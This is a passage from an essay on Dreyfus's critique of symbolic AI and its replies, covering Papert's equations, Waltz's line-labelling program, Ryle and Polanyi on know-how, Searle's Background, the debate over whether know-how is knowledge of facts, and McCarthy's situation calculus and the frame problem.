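Dreyfus also presents Weizenbaum's scheme as more rigid than it was. Weizenbaum wrote that an observer often settles on a context by testing one hypothesis after another, and may later discover that it was the wrong one. When somebody introduces a new context, the conversation goes back up the tree and reorganises it. He also thought that people understand one another only to within "acceptable tolerances", which depend on their purpose. If so, a machine could stop looking for wider contexts once it knew enough for its task, but somebody else would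 have to set that task. Weizenbaum wrote another script, for calculations, with about a dozen key words. He noted that "Let me try to define what the call of the sea means" contains five of them, and that the program would reply that it did not understand.

### Rules for applying rules

Dreyfus had already made a parallel argument about rules, which he took from Wittgenstein. Suppose a host follows the rule "Give the visitor the most comfortable chair." He needs some way to tell whether the plumber counts as a visitor, and whether comfort means softness or support for a bad back. If he uses further rules to decide, he needs still more rules to apply those. Wittgenstein compared a rule to a signpost, which doesn't show whether to go the way its finger points or the opposite way, and adding more signposts doesn't remove the doubt in principle.

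People do follow signposts, so the series must end somewhere. Dreyfus says that Wittgenstein and the AI researchers agree on this but disagree about where it ends. For Wittgenstein, the stopping place varies, because people add as many rules as the situation requires until the right application is obvious to them. Whether a particular signpost leaves room for doubt is a matter of experience. For a digital computer, the stopping place is fixed in advance. The machine responds directly to holes in a punched card or the pattern of light in a television camera, much as a herring gull chick pecks at a red spot, and follows rules from then on.

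So the regress of rules is no obstacle to a machine as such. A computer needs no rule for carrying out its most basic instructions, because its circuits simply carry them out. Dreyfus accepts this, and objects instead that human behaviour is too flexible to rest on fixed triggers. He admits that to refute the AI researchers completely he would have to show that nobody can analyse the world into determinate data, and the regress of contexts is part of his attempt to do so. (Gilbert Ryle and John Searle used related regresses to argue about know-how and the background.)

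His objection to fixed triggers confuses two ways in which data can be fixed. Data can be definite when they enter the machine without having the same significance every time. A hole in a punched card, for example, is always a hole, but it may stand for a digit, a letter or part of an instruction, depending on the program and the other holes.

### Papert's equations

Papert had made much the same point in his 1968 memo, against an earlier version of the argument. In the RAND report, Dreyfus had described a circle. Each word in a sentence contributes to the meaning of the context, and the context helps to determine each word, so a computer would have to settle every word before it could settle any. Papert answered that one might as well say that nobody can solve the equations

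*x* + *y* = 101
*x* − *y* = 99

because *y* must be known before *x*, and *x* before *y*. Adding them gives 2*x* = 200, so *x* = 100 and *y* = 1. The expression "*x* + *y*" is definite as a string of symbols throughout, although its terms have no definite values until the end. Papert thought Dreyfus had confused these two senses of "determinate".

A program can also reach the answer by guessing and correcting, though some methods fail. Suppose it guesses that *y* = 0. The top equation then gives *x* = 101, and the bottom one gives *y* = 2. Putting *y* = 2 back into the top equation gives *x* = 99, which makes *y* = 0 again, so the program is in the sort of loop that Dreyfus described. But if it moves *y* only halfway towards each new value, *y* goes from 0 to 1, the correct value, and stays there. Mutual dependence can therefore trap a badly designed method even when a good one would find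 the answer. Some mutually dependent equations have no solution, such as the pair *x* + *y* = 101 and *x* + *y* = 99.

The same method works for a chair and a room. Suppose that a robot looks through a half-open door and sees an upright panel of slats with a flat board in front of it. The panel may be the back of a chair or the side of a cot, and the board may be a seat or a toy shelf. The room may be a dining room or a nursery. Let *b*, *s* and *r* be the program's confidence, from 0 to 1, that the panel is a chair back, that the board is a seat and that the room is a dining room. A programmer might connect them like this:

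*b* = 0.2 + 0.5*s* + 0.25*r*
*s* = 0.2 + 0.5*b* + 0.25*r*
*r* = 0.4 + 0.25*b* + 0.25*s*

The first number in each line is the support the thing gets from its own appearance, and the rest comes from its neighbours. The program starts all three values at 0.5 and recalculates them in each round.

| Round | Panel is a chair back | Board is a seat | Room is a dining room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
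| 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

All three values approach 0.8 whatever the starting guess, because the weights in each line add up to less than 1. The program settles the parts and the room together. The room also affects what the parts mean. If the wallpaper has rabbits on it, the programmer's clues might reduce the room's own support from 0.4 to 0.1. The values then settle at 0.4 for the dining room and 0.6 for each part, although the slats and the board look the same as before.

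In 1972 Dreyfus still wrote that a computer must break this mutual determination down into separate operations, and so must fix the context before it can interpret anything within it. The table is a counterexample, because each round consists of separate operations and the context still changes along with everything else.

### Recursive definitions and programs for drawings

Dreyfus had pointed out a related circle in chess, where defining when a piece is in danger eventually requires considering whether other pieces are in danger. Papert replied that programmers often define a thing partly in terms of itself, and that such a recursive definition is harmless if done properly. For example, the factorial of 0 is 1, and the factorial of any larger whole number *n* is *n* times the factorial of *n* − 1. To find the factorial of 3, a program works down to 0 and multiplies 3 × 2 × 1 × 1, which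 is 6.

One could define a firm support for a chair in the same way, as either the ground or something rigid that rests on a firm support. A program checking a chair on a platform would check the platform, then the ground beneath it, and stop. Without the clause about the ground, it would never stop checking. A recursive definition doesn't escape Dreyfus's dilemma, because it needs a final case that the program accepts without further checking. This does no harm if somebody has chosen a suitable final case, but a robot putting out chairs on a frozen pond would wrongly accept the ice as ground.

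Papert's working example of mutual dependence was Adolfo Guzman's program, which combined T-shaped junctions with other weak clues. *Computer Recognition of Three-Dimensional Objects in a Visual Scene* (Guzman-Arenas, 1968), a thesis that Minsky supervised, describes how to divide a scene into separate bodies and find its background, even when the input is inaccurate. Dreyfus had claimed that no machine could see an outline drawing of a transparent cube first in one orientation and then in the other, as people do. Papert said that Guzman's program could do this with only a trivial adaptation.

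A stronger example, from the same year as Dreyfus's book, is Waltz's (1972) *Generating Semantic Descriptions From Drawings of Scenes With Shadows*. It describes a program meant to interpret every line in a drawing of flat-sided objects, for example as the edge of a body or of a shadow. Waltz gave the program a dictionary of the physically possible readings of each type of junction. A fork, where three lines meet like a Y, had almost 3,000 readings even before the program considered which way the surfaces faced. The program repeatedly applied the simple rule that a line must have the same reading at both ends. If the junction at one end allowed a line to be a solid edge or a shadow, and the junction at the other end allowed a shadow or a crack, the line had to be a shadow. The program then removed every reading of either junction that required the line to be anything else, which could rule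 out readings at the next junction along.

Waltz expected this to be a preliminary step before a long search through the remaining combinations. He was amazed when it left exactly one reading for each line in the first few scenes. In more complicated drawings a few lines remained ambiguous, including some he could not decide himself. He had also worried that the program might be caught in a circle, needing to know about the hidden parts of an object to identify the edges that hide them, and needing to identify those edges to know where the hidden parts were. But comparing neighbouring junctions was usually enough.

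In 1965 Dreyfus wrote that a digital computer lacks "ambiguity tolerance" by definition. Waltz calls tolerance for ambiguity central to the philosophy of his program, which keeps every possible reading until something rules it out.

### Who chose the unknowns

Papert's reply refutes the claim that mutual dependence is a vicious circle, but it doesn't explain where the equations come from. In the example of the half-open door, the programmer chose the three things to settle, the two possible readings of each, and how strongly each thing bore on the others. Suppose the room is a window display in a furniture shop. The slats and the board are still a back and a seat, but nobody is going to eat there. The program would still reach 0.8 for "dining room", because it can only choose among the readings the programmer listed.

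The programmer could add "shop" to the list, along with price tags as a clue. But the weight each clue deserves also depends on the setting. Slats are better evidence of a chair in the house of a couple without children than in a house with a new baby, where they might belong to a cot. The program could treat the weights as further unknowns and use other clues to determine them, but those clues would need weights too. Someone has to stop adding clues, and that person, who knows what matters in rooms with chairs, has then chosen the context within which the program works.

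Waltz writes that the entries in his dictionary define "the universe of the program". He could add entries systematically and be confident about where to stop, because geometry limits the ways in which flat surfaces meet at a corner. There is no comparable limit on the occasions on which people put out chairs.

How much this helps Dreyfus depends on what people can do. People also mistake a stage set for a real room, so a machine need not have every possibility on its list from the start. But someone who picks up a loaf and finds it is painted plaster can think of a stage set without having considered one before. A program with a fixed list could at most report that none of its readings fits. Papert's method can therefore handle any context that somebody has foreseen, but a machine would need a way to extend its own list to deal with others.

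The number of combinations is also a problem. Twenty ambiguous things with three readings each have about 3.5 billion. Repeated adjustment avoids trying them all, but with more complicated rules than those in the example it may settle on a wrong answer or never settle. Papert insisted that he was not denying such difficulties. He wrote that nobody yet knew the best way for a computer to solve even a large set of simple equations, and that the problem was harder when the relations between the unknowns were less mathematical. Bar-Hillel had warned against judging progress by the number of combinations a program eliminates. A program that cut the possible translations of a twenty-word Russian sentence from tens of thousands to about eighty would seem to have completed most of the task, but he thought the rest would take many times the effort. Waltz's results suggest that this is not always so,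 at least in a small and regular world.

### Carrying the last situation forward

Dreyfus himself considered two ways out of his dilemma. One is that people seldom have to recognise a situation from scratch, because they treat it as a continuation or modification of the one before. A guest who has been at a wedding lunch for an hour does not wonder what the empty chair next to her means, because she saw her neighbour get up to dance and expects him back. With expectations carried over from a moment ago, she can pick out what is worth noticing now without a hierarchy of contexts.

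Dreyfus objects that for a programmer this merely turns the hierarchy into a series in time. The machine needs a previous situation to recognise the present one, and it needed a still earlier situation to recognise the previous one. Either the series goes back for ever or it starts with a context that the machine had no means of recognising.

The objection shows that carrying a situation forward can't fully explain how a context is recognised, but it makes the regress look worse than it is. Contexts may widen without an obvious limit, but each person's series of situations began in infancy or before birth, so there must be some way of starting it. A machine's makers can start its series by telling it where it is when they switch it on. The machine would still have to work out which of its expectations each new event has changed, which logicians call the frame problem.

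A harder case for this proposal is the person who turns on a television in the middle of a programme and knows within seconds that it is a courtroom drama. Their surroundings a moment earlier, a sofa and a cup of tea, don't help them recognise it. People evidently recognise some contexts without relying on the one they were just in, using what they have learned over many years.

### Starting from a baby's responses

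Dreyfus argues in *What Computers Can't Do* that computers have limits, but he also suggests how the series of contexts might begin. Human babies seem to be born with responses to a few things that matter for survival, such as nipples and smiles. He writes that programming such reflexes into a computer and letting it learn "might be a way out of the context recognition problem".

He had two reservations. One was that nobody in AI was trying it, since researchers wanted to produce a fully formed adult intelligence. In a note he mentions a single exception, a program by Thomas Jones at MIT that modelled a baby's learning in its first few weeks. The program discovered causes and effects and worked backwards from a goal to a movement it could make, which is how it learned to suck its thumb, among other things. Dreyfus thought the work too rudimentary to judge, but wrote that if it became a trend,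 the goal and methods of AI would have changed completely. This reservation no longer applies, since learning is now the usual way to build AI systems.

His other reservation is that learning only hides the original dilemma. A baby starts with fixed responses to fixed features, and an adult responds flexibly, according to the situation. If fixed features were enough to produce adult behaviour, he argues, the adult's flexibility would be an illusion. If they are not enough, the child must already be using a situation to interpret what it meets. Nobody has explained how it came to do so, and the move from fixed to flexible responses "remains as obscure as before".

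There seem to be many intermediate steps that this argument doesn't allow for. A toddler might at first try to sit on anything firm at the right height. After his mother lifts him off a coffee table, he becomes wary of surfaces with cups on them. Later he finds that he may sit on the same table when the cups are gone and his grandfather is telling a story. He never needs to recognise "a social occasion" from outside. His response comes to depend on more of his surroundings, one feature at a time, and later learning can override anything he learned before.

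This argument has the same flaw as the one about triggers. Dreyfus infers that if a learner starts with fixed features, those features must keep a fixed significance. But learning can begin from an inborn response that experience later changes. A learner that gave a surface one meaning on its first day and another after a thousand corrections would have more than reflexes, even though it hadn't understood situations from the start.

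Part of the objection survives, because when the toddler's mother lifts him off the table, he could connect her disapproval with the cups, the colour of the rug, the time of day or many other things. If he has to know which of these are relevant before he can learn, the problem of relevance returns. Inborn preferences narrow the choice, and so does repetition, since the rug is the same colour on days when nobody objects. Whether they narrow it enough for a machine to reach adult common sense has to be tested by experiment, and an argument about regresses can't settle it in advance.

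Dreyfus's solution was to deny that facts and situations are separate. On this view there are no neutral facts, and an intelligent being must already be in a situation to have any facts to interpret. He thought this excluded digital computers, which take in their data piece by piece. But children get into situations by growing up, through physical processes in the brain and body. Dreyfus also limited his conclusion to analysis in terms of rules and separate elements, "as opposed to the level of the laws of physics". That leaves room for a machine that learns what matters without anyone having written it down as facts.

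## Whether background understanding consists of facts at all

If people seldom work out what situation they are in, they must understand it in some other way. Dreyfus later answered that they rely on know-how. On this view, nobody can break an understanding of chairs into facts because much of it never consisted of facts. This is meaning (d) of "cannot be listed". It differs from the holism in meaning (c) because a written description of whistling can make sense by itself and still not enable anyone to whistle.

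### Ryle's regress

The best-known argument for (d) comes from the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, attacked the view that people act intelligently by first considering the relevant truths, and called its defenders intellectualists. He imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent can recite them all, but still plays badly, because he doesn't notice when a maxim applies or see how to follow it. The argument has four premises:

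1. A truth helps someone to act only if they apply it, and they can apply it well or badly.
2. Applying it well takes know-how.
3. If all know-how were knowledge of truths, applying one truth well would take knowledge of a second truth, about how to apply the first.
4. They would then have to apply the second truth well too, and so on, so nobody could ever begin to act intelligently.

Since people do act intelligently, some know-how is not knowledge of truths. Ryle adds a puzzle from Lewis Carroll, in which a pupil accepts the premises of an argument but can't see that the conclusion follows. His teacher gives him another premise, that if the first ones are true then so is the conclusion. The pupil accepts this too and still doesn't see it. He lacks the ability to draw the inference, and no further premise will supply it.

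Critics have questioned the first premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives Carl Ginet's example of someone who leaves a room by turning the knob and pushing the door. They use their knowledge that this opens the door, but automatically, without a separate act of applying it. If some knowledge leads straight to action, the series can stop there. Ryle's defenders reply that this doesn't cover cases such as remembering to check the blind spot when reversing a car, where using the right fact at the right moment is itself intelligent.

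A computer's circuits end this series, as they end the regress of rules. A program that stores "if it is a chair, it has a seat" and "it is a chair" derives "it has a seat" because a procedure writes down the conclusion. Ryle's argument does show that a list of facts does nothing unless something uses it. Minsky could agree, because he had asked for processes as well as knowledge.

Ryle also thought that skills can be described. He wrote that one can always in principle explain why a skilled person tends to succeed, and that people extract principles from practice, as Mrs Beeton did from cooking. In his later book *The Concept of Mind*, he compares people who use concepts well but cannot state the rules for them with people who know their way around their own parish but cannot read a map of it. A surveyor could still map the parish, which suggests that someone else could state the rules.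 The argument therefore supports (d) but gives no reason to think that a program could not have the skill.

### Polanyi on knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a friend's face among a thousand others, but usually cannot say how they do it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

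1. To recognise a face or perform a skill, people rely on many details.
2. While they do so they attend to the whole, and often cannot say which details they are relying on.
3. If they turn their attention to the details, they tend to lose the whole, as when a pianist starts to think about her fingers and stumbles.
4. So people have knowledge that they cannot put into words.

Ryle had made a similar remark about experts, who "cannot tell us what they know" and can only show it by performing well.

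Polanyi's claim is about what the skilled person can tell, and somebody else may be able to tell more. In his example of cycling, a cyclist who begins to fall to one side steers to that side, and for a given lean the turn has to be four times as wide at twice the speed. Few cyclists know this rule, and learning it would not keep a beginner upright, but an engineer could build it into a robot.

Polanyi also discussed a police method for reconstructing a face that a witness can't describe in words. The witness picks the closest matches from a collection of pictures of noses, mouths and other features, and the police assemble them into a likeness. Polanyi pointed out that the witness still can't say how they match the pictures with what they remember. But the example also shows that what people can tell depends partly on the means they have for telling it.

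### Searle's Background

John Searle, Dreyfus's colleague at Berkeley, reached a similar position from the study of language. Searle (1980), in *The Background of Meaning*, holds that sentences rely on "assumptions and practices that are not representable as a part of the meaning". In his book *Intentionality* (1983) he describes a set of abilities, which he calls the Background, that make it possible for people to mean anything at all. Schmitz (2013), in *Social Rules and the Social Background*, illustrates it with someone who is told to cut a cake and runs over it with a lawnmower. They have not done what they were told, although "cut" means the same here as in "cut the grass". One can set out the argument in five steps:

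1. "Cut" has the same literal meaning in "cut the grass" and "cut the cake".
2. Different actions count as obeying the two orders. (Searle calls what would count as obeying an order its conditions of satisfaction.)
3. So the literal meaning does not fix these conditions without help from what people ordinarily do with grass and cake.
4. Describing those practices in more sentences does not finish the job, because the new sentences need a background too.
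5. So what finally fixes the conditions is not a further description but a set of abilities.

The same is true of "Bring me a chair". The speaker doesn't mention that the chair should arrive in one piece. If the speaker adds this, the helper could still deliver it nailed inside a crate.

The third step is about holism, because it makes the meaning of an order depend on a wider practice. The fourth resembles the regress of contexts, although Schmitz reports that Searle denied using a regress argument. Only the fifth is about skill, and even if the fourth is right, the fifth shows only that the series ends in something other than a sentence. Searle thought that Background abilities are physical structures in the brain, and the five steps don't rule out a machine having other structures that serve the same function.

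Searle also explained how people could conform to customs without storing them as facts. After hitting the ball, an experienced baseball player runs to first base out of habit. He doesn't consult the rule, even unconsciously, though the rule explains why he acquired the habit. Similarly, children in a house where only their grandfather uses the armchair by the fire may come to walk past it without thinking of a rule.

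Schmitz sees a dilemma in this account. If Background abilities never appear in conscious thought or action, it is a mystery what they do. If they do appear there, the theory adds little to the obvious point that people have abilities with a basis in the brain. He suggests that these abilities produce experiences with nonconceptual content, such as a sense that it is one's turn to speak, which differs from the belief that it is. *Exposing the background* defends a more radical view, that the most basic, biological part of the background has no content at all. If Schmitz is right, the background need not consist of either facts or bare skills. For example, someone could have a sense that a chair will not hold them but not believe any statement to that effect.

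### The case that know-how is knowledge of facts

For decades most philosophers accepted Ryle's distinction. Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, rejected it and argued that know-how is a kind of knowledge of facts. One argument starts from English grammar. If Mary knows where to sit, she knows an answer to the question "Where should I sit?", for instance that she should take the chair by the window. "Mary knows how to sit" has the same form, so it should likewise mean that she knows an answer to the question "How could I sit?" That is, for some way of sitting *w*, Mary knows that *w* is a way for her to sit. She needs to know only one such way, just as someone with a single recipe knows how to make pasta.

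Another argument comes from what people do on purpose. Katherine Hawley describes Susie, who tries to annoy Joe by smoking. Whenever she smokes, she taps on her cigarette pack without noticing, and the tapping is what annoys him. Susie can annoy Joe, and does so whenever she tries, but it seems wrong to say that she knows how. She appears not to know a fact about the means. Conversely, a pianist who loses her arms seems to know how to play, although she no longer can. Ryle's side can answer that the pianist keeps a general ability and lacks only the circumstances for using it.

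The most obvious objection is that someone can know the fact and still lack the skill. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a swimming instructor points to a swimmer and tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner correctly believes this but would still drown. Rusu (2025), in *Practical Modes of Presentation*, makes the same point about football, where someone can know that one should kick the ball in a certain way without knowing how to score.

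Stanley and Williamson reply that the beginner knows the fact but does not grasp it under a "practical mode of presentation". A mode of presentation is a way of thinking of something, and it can affect what people do. A man may see in a shop mirror that somebody has ink on his chin, but reach for a handkerchief only when he realises he is looking at himself. Similarly, the beginner has in mind a way of swimming he has seen, but does not think of it in the way that would let him swim.

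Many critics find this answer obscure or circular. They suspect that thinking of swimming "practically" is just knowing how to swim. If so, the theory assumes what it is meant to explain. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that appealing to such modes doesn't solve the problem. Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, says that Stanley and Williamson give no reason to take their proposal seriously.

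The argument from grammar also depends heavily on English. French speakers say "Marie sait nager", literally "Marie knows to swim", with no word for "how". Russian has a separate verb for this kind of knowing, which can't be followed by a question or a "that" clause. Defenders answer that if the French and Russian sentences are true in the same circumstances as their English equivalents, the same theory should apply to them.

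Yuri Cath's objection concerns luck. In his example, Charlie learns how to change a light bulb from the one correct page of a manual that its disgruntled author has filled with errors. Most philosophers would deny that he *knows* that this is the way to do it, since he read a correct page by luck. Yet he seems to know how to change a bulb. If so, this kind of luck can rule out ordinary factual knowledge without ruling out know-how. Intuitions about the case differ, and a 2019 experimental study of them had mixed results.

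Surgery for epilepsy left a patient known as H.M. unable to form new memories of facts or events. Yet over ten trials he got better at tracing a star while watching only its reflection in a mirror. This suggests that a skill can improve with no lasting gain in factual knowledge. Defenders of Stanley and Williamson point out that H.M. had to be told what the task was each time before he could begin. Most likely, he needed both the instructions and a skill that the instructions did not contain.

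Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how to*, calls Stanley and Williamson's account highly contested and notes that it led to new theories on both sides. Work from 2025 and 2026 does not suggest that philosophers have since agreed. Longworth (2025) asks whether factual knowledge is itself a capacity, which would bring factual knowledge closer to know-how instead of the reverse. Matthews (2026), in *Knowing How to be Vicious*, argues that a full account of intellectual vices needs know-how as well as truth and knowledge of facts. Philosophers also disagree about whether the modern debate concerns Ryle's question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* argues that by "knowledge-that" Ryle meant considering a recipe or instruction to guide one's actions. If so, he could accept that facts guide people who never consider them.

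### Whether a practical fact could go on Minsky's list

If Stanley and Williamson are right, the entry for sitting down would be "*This* is a way for me to sit down", where the sitter grasps "this" practically. In a later book, Stanley describes a punch-drunk boxer who re-enacts his style and says, "This is the way I fight against a southpaw." The boxer has put his knowledge into words, but only with the help of a demonstration. A machine could learn nothing from the sentence if it were written on a list without the demonstration. So know-how could be knowledge of facts even though those facts were useless as elements of knowledge in Minsky's sense.

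A later version by Carlotta Pavese suits Minsky better. She compares having a practical grasp of a task to having a computer program for it. The program breaks the task into the smallest operations the system can already carry out and specifies how to combine them. If a robot can turn its hip and knee motors to any given angle, its practical grasp of sitting could be a sequence of such turns. An engineer could write the sequence down and copy it to every robot of the same design. But the sequence would be useless to a robot with different joints, and it does not include the ability to turn a motor.

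The philosophical debate about know-how therefore can't settle whether Minsky or Dreyfus is right. Even if know-how is knowledge of facts, those facts may help only someone who already has the right body and skills, and if it is something else, a program might still reproduce it.

### Instructions for sitting down

Written instructions for an ordinary chair show how different the gaps can be.

| Instruction | What it leaves unsaid | What fills the gap |
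|---|---|---|
| Stand with your back to the chair | How close to stand | A fact: your legs should almost touch the seat |
| Bend your hips and knees and lean forward | How far to lean at each moment | A skill: keeping your weight over your feet as your hips move back |
| Lower yourself onto the seat | How much to slow down, and when to let go | Partly skill, partly the body: the thigh muscles act as a brake and flesh softens the landing |
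| Sit back | Which position is comfortable | Mostly the body and the chair: you shift about until nothing presses |
| At an interview, look neither stiff nor careless | What counts as stiff or careless | Custom, and skill in responding to the interviewer |

The first gap can be filled by adding another sentence. The second involves a skill, like cycling. Few people could state the rule that, when sitting down, the body's centre of mass must stay above the feet until the seat takes the weight, and stating it would not help them balance. But a robot's maker could use the rule by having the robot measure its balance many times a second and correct its lean. A machine may therefore follow a written rule to do what a person does by skill.

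In the next two rows, some of what is missing is neither a skill nor a fact that the sitter uses. Wu and colleagues simulated a body that had no instructions for sitting but often landed in a sitting position because of gravity, the shape of its parts and the limits of its joints. They had to describe all of these as facts to build the simulation, but the sitter need not know any of them. In 1972 Dreyfus made a similar point about planets, which do not solve equations as they go round the sun. Facts can describe how someone sits, but this does not show that the sitter's understanding consists of facts.

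The interview is the hardest case for Minsky. Whether a posture looks stiff depends on the job, the chair and how the interviewer is sitting, and each rule one adds ("lean forward when she does") has exceptions. Meanings (c) and (d) both apply here. As Gehrman and Schwenkler explain, Dreyfus thought that a skilled person feels drawn towards a balance with the situation without knowing beforehand what that balance will be. A robot that corrects its lean does something comparable, but only because its makers can specify how to measure physical balance. Nobody has written down a comparable measure for sitting well at an interview. Dreyfus's claim that skills cannot readily be written as facts is therefore much stronger for social skills than for bodily ones.

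### Papert's sealed machine

Even if nobody can state what counts as sitting stiffly, it does not follow that no program can recognise it. The sealed computer that Papert imagined in 1968, which sorts cubes into two stacks, is a counterexample to that inference.

Suppose the machine puts cubes wider than five centimetres on the left and cubes narrower than four on the right. For sizes in between, it adds up its camera's brightness readings and puts the cube on the left if the total is even. Observers would soon work out that big cubes go left and small ones right. They might never explain the middle sizes, because no rule based on the cubes' size, colour or shape is correct, and the slightest change in the light can send the same cube to the other stack. So a program only a few lines long can follow a criterion that no one can state in terms of the cubes' features.

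Papert distinguished two things people might want when they ask for a formal account of "game". One is a description of how games differ from other things in features such as players and prizes. The other is a description of the process that identifies games, such as a program or the events in a brain. The second may exist even if the first does not.

Papert also told of a young woman who wanted to know exactly how his laboratory's robot recognised building blocks. Saying that the robot looked for a block's nine visible edges was not enough, because it might still recognise a block when it saw only six. If it saw four, it might look again, and she wanted to know when it did that and what "look" meant. She never understood, but she concluded that the subject was beyond her, not that the machine had a mysterious power. Papert suspected that she might have drawn the opposite conclusion if they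 had been discussing how people recognise blocks.

Dreyfus could answer that the example shows only that being unable to state a criterion doesn't prove that no program exists. It doesn't show that there is a program for sitting well at an interview. Somebody had to write the cube program, and to write one for interviews by hand, a programmer would first have to say something about what makes a posture look stiff. So for hand-written programs, which were all that symbolic AI had, being unable to state the criterion is a real obstacle.

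He could also appeal to experience, since skilled people are not aware of following rules. Gehrman and Schwenkler quote Sean Kelly, a former student of Dreyfus and Searle, who compares some philosophers to a child who finds the refrigerator light on whenever she opens the door and concludes that it is always on. Philosophers make the same mistake if they find intentions when they pay attention to what they are doing and conclude that the intentions are always there. This is a good reason not to assume that experts follow rules unconsciously. But the appeal to experience can't rule out processes that people don't notice. Papert remarked, for example, that he sees no sign of the separate cells in his retina when he looks at the clear blue sky.

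Dreyfus could best answer by accepting the example, because the rule about even totals is no more a fact about cubes than the instruction "MOVEM FOO BAR" is. If a machine recognised chairs by thousands of such steps, it would not be using a list of facts about legs, fatigue and furniture. Dreyfus could then keep his claim that no set of facts is enough to understand a chair, but he would have to give up any claim that this prevents a digital computer from recognising one.

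## Logical systems that represent context

Some AI researchers thought that logic could represent context directly, so that a program could reason about an occasion in the same way as it reasons about a chair. John McCarthy (1927–2011) was the most persistent of them. He gave artificial intelligence its name and founded MIT's first AI group with Minsky before moving to Stanford. His 1958 paper *Programs with Common Sense* described the advice taker, a program that would hold its knowledge as sentences of logic and deduce from them what to do.

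In McCarthy's example, a man at his desk at home wants to go to the airport. The program has facts such as at(I, desk), at(desk, home) and at(car, home), and one of its rules is that a person can walk between any two places in a walkable area. From seventeen premises, the program deduces that the man can walk to his car and drive to the airport, and the deduction ends with a command to walk to the car. McCarthy himself never built the program. In *The rationalist approach to AI*, McCarthy (1986) wrote that he had never thought the conceptual problems were solved well enough for him to begin.

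Bar-Hillel, who took part in the discussion of the 1958 paper, said it belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". His main objection was about relevance. Even if a machine held millions of facts, it would have to pick out the few it needed as premises, and he did not think any program could do this for every problem. McCarthy had seen this difficulty and had written that the advice taker's intelligence, if it had any, would lie in the procedures for choosing premises, not in the deduction. He suggested filing facts under the goals they serve, much as Minsky did later. The program would look first under "want to be at the airport" and then under the more general "want to be somewhere".

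### Being at home

In the version of the paper in Minsky's 1968 collection, McCarthy also defined a situation as the complete state of affairs at an instant. Dreyfus objected that this confuses a human situation with the physical state of the universe. McCarthy's formula At(I, home)(*s*) means that I am at home in situation *s*. But someone can be at home while in the back garden. Someone standing in a house they have bought may also not be at home, because they haven't moved their furniture in yet. Being at home also depends on owning or renting the place, and a pattern of ink on paper is not enough by itself to transfer ownership.

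Dreyfus accepted that a particular situation may be identical with a particular physical state, but he denied that a *type* of situation matches a type of physical state. The same type of situation can recur with different people and objects, and one arrangement of matter can be several situations at once. For example, a chair in an auction room may be a bargain to a dealer and a painful sight to the widow who is selling it.

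This is a good objection to McCarthy's definition, but it barely weakens his logic. A programmer can use the term "at home" without defining it in terms of positions and masses, and can add statements about rent, furniture and gardens. The machine would still need a way to find out whether someone is at home, but it could ask them or infer it from a tenancy agreement.

### What moving a chair leaves unchanged

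McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, developed this idea into the situation calculus, a logic in which each action leads from one situation to another. Suppose that Ann carries a red chair from the kitchen to the garden. A programmer can write

location(chair, result(move(chair, garden), *s*)) = garden,

which means that after someone moves the chair to the garden, it is in the garden. But nothing follows about its colour. As far as logic is concerned, moving a chair might turn it blue, so the programmer has to add a sentence, called a frame axiom, to the effect that moving things leaves their colour alone. The program needs another for the number of legs, another for the position of the table, and more for what painting or selling a chair leaves unchanged. With 50 kinds of action and 200 properties, there could be nearly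 10,000 of these sentences. This is the frame problem. A blanket rule that moving a chair changes only the chair's own location would be wrong, because a cushion on the seat goes along with it, though a cat asleep underneath does not.

The qualification problem concerns what could stop an action from working. McCarthy's usual example was rowing a boat across a river, where one can always invent an unusual condition that would prevent it. The same is true of sitting on an empty chair. The paint might be wet, or the sitter might have both legs in plaster.

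### Reasoning by default

McCarthy's answer to the qualification problem was to let programs draw conclusions that they might later have to withdraw. In ordinary logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion. People do not reason like this, since they expect to be able to sit on a chair until they hear that its seat is missing. One can write their expectation as

chair(*x*) ∧ ¬ab(*x*) → can-sit-on(*x*),

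where ab(*x*) means that *x* is abnormal in some way that matters for sitting. In 1980 McCarthy published a method called circumscription, in which a program assumes that as few things are abnormal as the known facts allow. If it knows only that something is a chair, it concludes that one can sit on it. If it then learns that the seat is missing, and that chairs without seats are abnormal, it withdraws the conclusion. The programmer can add further exceptions without rewriting the rule. Raymond Reiter published a different logic of defaults in the same year, as did Drew McDermott and Jon Doyle.

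McCarthy used the method against one of Dreyfus's objections, that computers cannot tolerate ambiguity. In his example, a law forbids attempts to bribe a public official, and somebody offers $5,000 to a man he takes to be the Commissioner of Motor Vehicles. The defendant's lawyer argues that the man was not an official because the Governor never signed his commission. A programmer who enters the law in a database does not have to foresee this defence, because the program can assume that the law is unambiguous in each case until somebody points out an ambiguity. McCarthy wrote that Dreyfus's puzzles had helped him construct such examples.

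The frame problem turned out to be harder. The obvious default is that things stay as they are, with every change counted as an abnormality. In 1986 Steve Hanks and McDermott showed that this can lead to absurd results. Their example involved a loaded gun, but the same problem arises with a chair. Someone saws most of the way through a leg, an hour passes, and a visitor sits down. The chair ought to collapse, but the logic equally allows that the leg mended itself during the hour and the chair held. Each outcome involves one abnormal change, so minimising abnormality gives no reason to prefer either.

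Reiter found a simpler treatment in 1991. For each property, the programmer writes one sentence that covers every action that can change it. For example, a chair is in the garden after an action if and only if somebody has just moved it there, or it was there already and nobody has just moved it away. The 200 properties then need about 200 sentences instead of 10,000. In 1997 Murray Shanahan published a book called *Solving the Frame Problem*, and by then the problem of how to write down the effects of known actions was largely solved. But "if and only if" requires the programmer to list everything that can move a chair, and the list may leave out something such as a flood.

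### Finding the relevant exception

None of these methods identifies the facts that matter, which Dreyfus had long thought harder than storing them. In 1972 he accepted that engineers might one day build a memory that could hold and search vast amounts of information, but he thought the machine would still lack a sense of the situation.

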